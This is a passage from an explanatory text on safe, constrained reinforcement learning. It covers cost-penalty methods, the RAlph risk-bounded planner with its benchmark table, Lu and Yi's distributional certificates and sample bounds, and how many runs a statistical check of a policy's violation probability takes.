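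Other methods store the accumulated cost instead and attach a penalty to it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) modifies two standard deep-learning algorithms in this way to handle limits on expected cost, chance constraints and CVaR. Because the agent sees exactly how much cost it has incurred, it can attribute a violation to particular actions more precisely. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts two penalties. The first becomes infinite once the budget runs out and is meant to keep the cost within budget with probability 1. The newer method bases each step's penalty on the change in a function of the accumulated constraint total. Over a run, these changes cancel except for the function's first and last values, and each change stays bounded, which helps prove limits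 on both lost reward and violations.

### Planning with an explicit risk bound

Linear programs for whole environments soon become too large. The RAlph algorithm, from *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020), instead solves a small linear program before every move. It adapts the game-playing program AlphaZero, which combines a search through possible continuations with learned predictions. For each state, RAlph predicts the future reward, the probability of failure and the likely actions.

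Before each move, RAlph builds a tree of possible continuations and uses the predictions to value its end points. It then solves a linear program over the tree to find the action probabilities that maximize estimated reward while keeping estimated risk within the bound. RAlph draws an action from these probabilities, observes the next state and updates the bound. For example, a bound of 0.6 falls to 0.2 if the agent survives an action that leads to failure half the time. If no plan in the tree meets the bound, RAlph raises the bound to the lowest risk available.

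Brázdil and colleagues acknowledge that RAlph has no formal guarantees because it relies on learned predictions. They tested it on mazes with traps that could destroy a robot, and on a random walk in which the agent fails if it loses all its wealth. They compared it with RAMCP, an earlier search algorithm without learned predictions, using 1,000 runs for each result.

| Task | States | Risk bound | RAlph's risk | RAlph's reward | RAMCP's risk | RAMCP's reward |
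|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 46.8 | 0.082 | 30.8 |
| Maze 1 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.196 | 52.4 | 0.193 | 45.1 |
| Maze 3 | 1,136 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 281.7 | 0.649 | 93.2 |
| Maze 4 | 6,553,600 | 0.1 | 0.062 | 1,311.1 | timed out | timed out |
| Random walk 1 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 23.3 | 0.234 | 17.8 |
| Random walk 2 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 97.3 | timed out | timed out |

RAlph's measured risk was within the bound in every case, though 94 failures in 1,000 runs in the smallest maze are also compatible with a true risk slightly above 0.1. RAlph also handled far larger problems than exact methods. Brázdil and colleagues cite a linear-programming method with formal guarantees whose largest published test had 752 states. They recommend it where guarantees matter more than scale.

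In one small maze, the robot could not walk directly towards the gold without risking a random shift into a trap. With a bound of 0 and some tuning, RAlph found a policy that kept the robot walking in circles in a safe area until a random shift carried it past the danger.

### Certificates that cover many policies at once

RAlph's risk estimates can be wrong, and testing each candidate policy separately requires new data for each one. Lu and Yi developed a test that uses one dataset for a whole class of policies. These policies are deterministic and choose an action based on the current state, the remaining cost budget and the number of steps taken.

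The test, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate, fills in a table of violation probabilities. The entry q(s, b, h) is the probability that a run in state s at step h, with remaining budget b, will eventually exceed its budget. For a given policy, each entry is an average of entries for the next step:

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b′, h + 1),

where a is the policy's action and b′ is what remains of the budget after the action's cost. To keep the table finite, the algorithm rounds the starting budget down and each cost up. Both adjustments can only make a policy look riskier than it is.

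The transition probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm samples the results of every action in every state. For each state and action, it forms a set of distributions close enough to the observed frequencies, and it fills in the table with the worst distribution in each set. If every set contains the true distribution, the table never understates the risk of any policy in the class, including one that the designer chooses after seeing the data.

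Lu and Yi prove that, with high probability, their algorithm returns a policy that meets the chance constraints. Its reward is close to that of the best policy in the class that meets the limits with a margin ρ to spare. The number of samples needed is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at most

|S||A| ( 1/((1 − γ)³α²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and α is the permitted loss of reward. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. The margin cannot be larger than the limit itself, so a limit of 0.001 makes 1/ρ² at least a million.

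The theorem assumes that each action has only a few possible results and that a separate planner can find the best certified policy. The planner may take a very long time, so the theorem bounds the data needed but not the computation. The restriction to deterministic policies is also a limitation, because it rules out the delivery robot's mixture.

Lu and Yi tested the algorithm on a simulated electricity network with 14 connection points and a battery. They required the probability that the accumulated overload of the power lines exceeded a threshold to be at most 0.15. They compared the algorithm with a method that limits expected cost to 0.045, which guarantees the same risk limit by Markov's inequality. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the certificate algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy in its class in all 60. The expected-cost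 method returned no policy in any test with up to 10,000 samples.

The best certified policy earned a reward of 4.464, compared with 4.455 for the best policy under the expected-cost limit. This difference is small, so the main benefit in this experiment was the smaller amount of data. A limit of 0.15 is also 150 times looser than the robot's, and the sample bound suggests that certifying much stricter limits could require far more samples.

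### How many runs a check takes

An inspector can check a finished policy without knowing how the designer found it. A robot exactly at the limit of 0.001 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of completing n independent runs without a violation, and this chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. After that many clean runs, the inspector can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the probability of a violation is below 0.001 per run. At 5,000 deliveries a year, the test would take about seven months.

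Many acceptable policies would fail this test. A robot with a violation probability of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 runs without a violation. The mixture with p = 0.1, which uses the whole permitted risk, would pass only 5 per cent of the time. In a longer test of about 25,500 runs that allows up to 17 violations, the robot with half the permitted risk would pass about 90 per cent of the time, while a robot exactly at the limit would still pass only about 5 per cent of the time. A designer who expects such a test has a reason to leave much of the permitted risk unused.

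The inspector also needs new runs for each candidate. If a designer tries 20 policies that are all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one completes 2,995 clean runs is 64 per cent. Lu and Yi's second algorithm, which learns randomised policies from complete runs, avoids this error by testing its final candidate on fresh runs and returning "unresolved" if the candidate fails. But their formula for the number of test runs is designed for any probability, not just small ones. It requires about 7.4 million runs for one limit, 95 per cent confidence and a margin of 0.001.

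In a simple case, the certificate that covers all policies at once needs fewer samples than that, but more than a test of one policy. Suppose a single step determines whether the robot enters the zone, and the designer must estimate the results of two actions, each with two possible outcomes. After 3,000 samples without an intrusion, the worst distribution in the set still has an intrusion probability of about 0.004. Reducing this to 0.001 takes about 13,200 samples without an intrusion.
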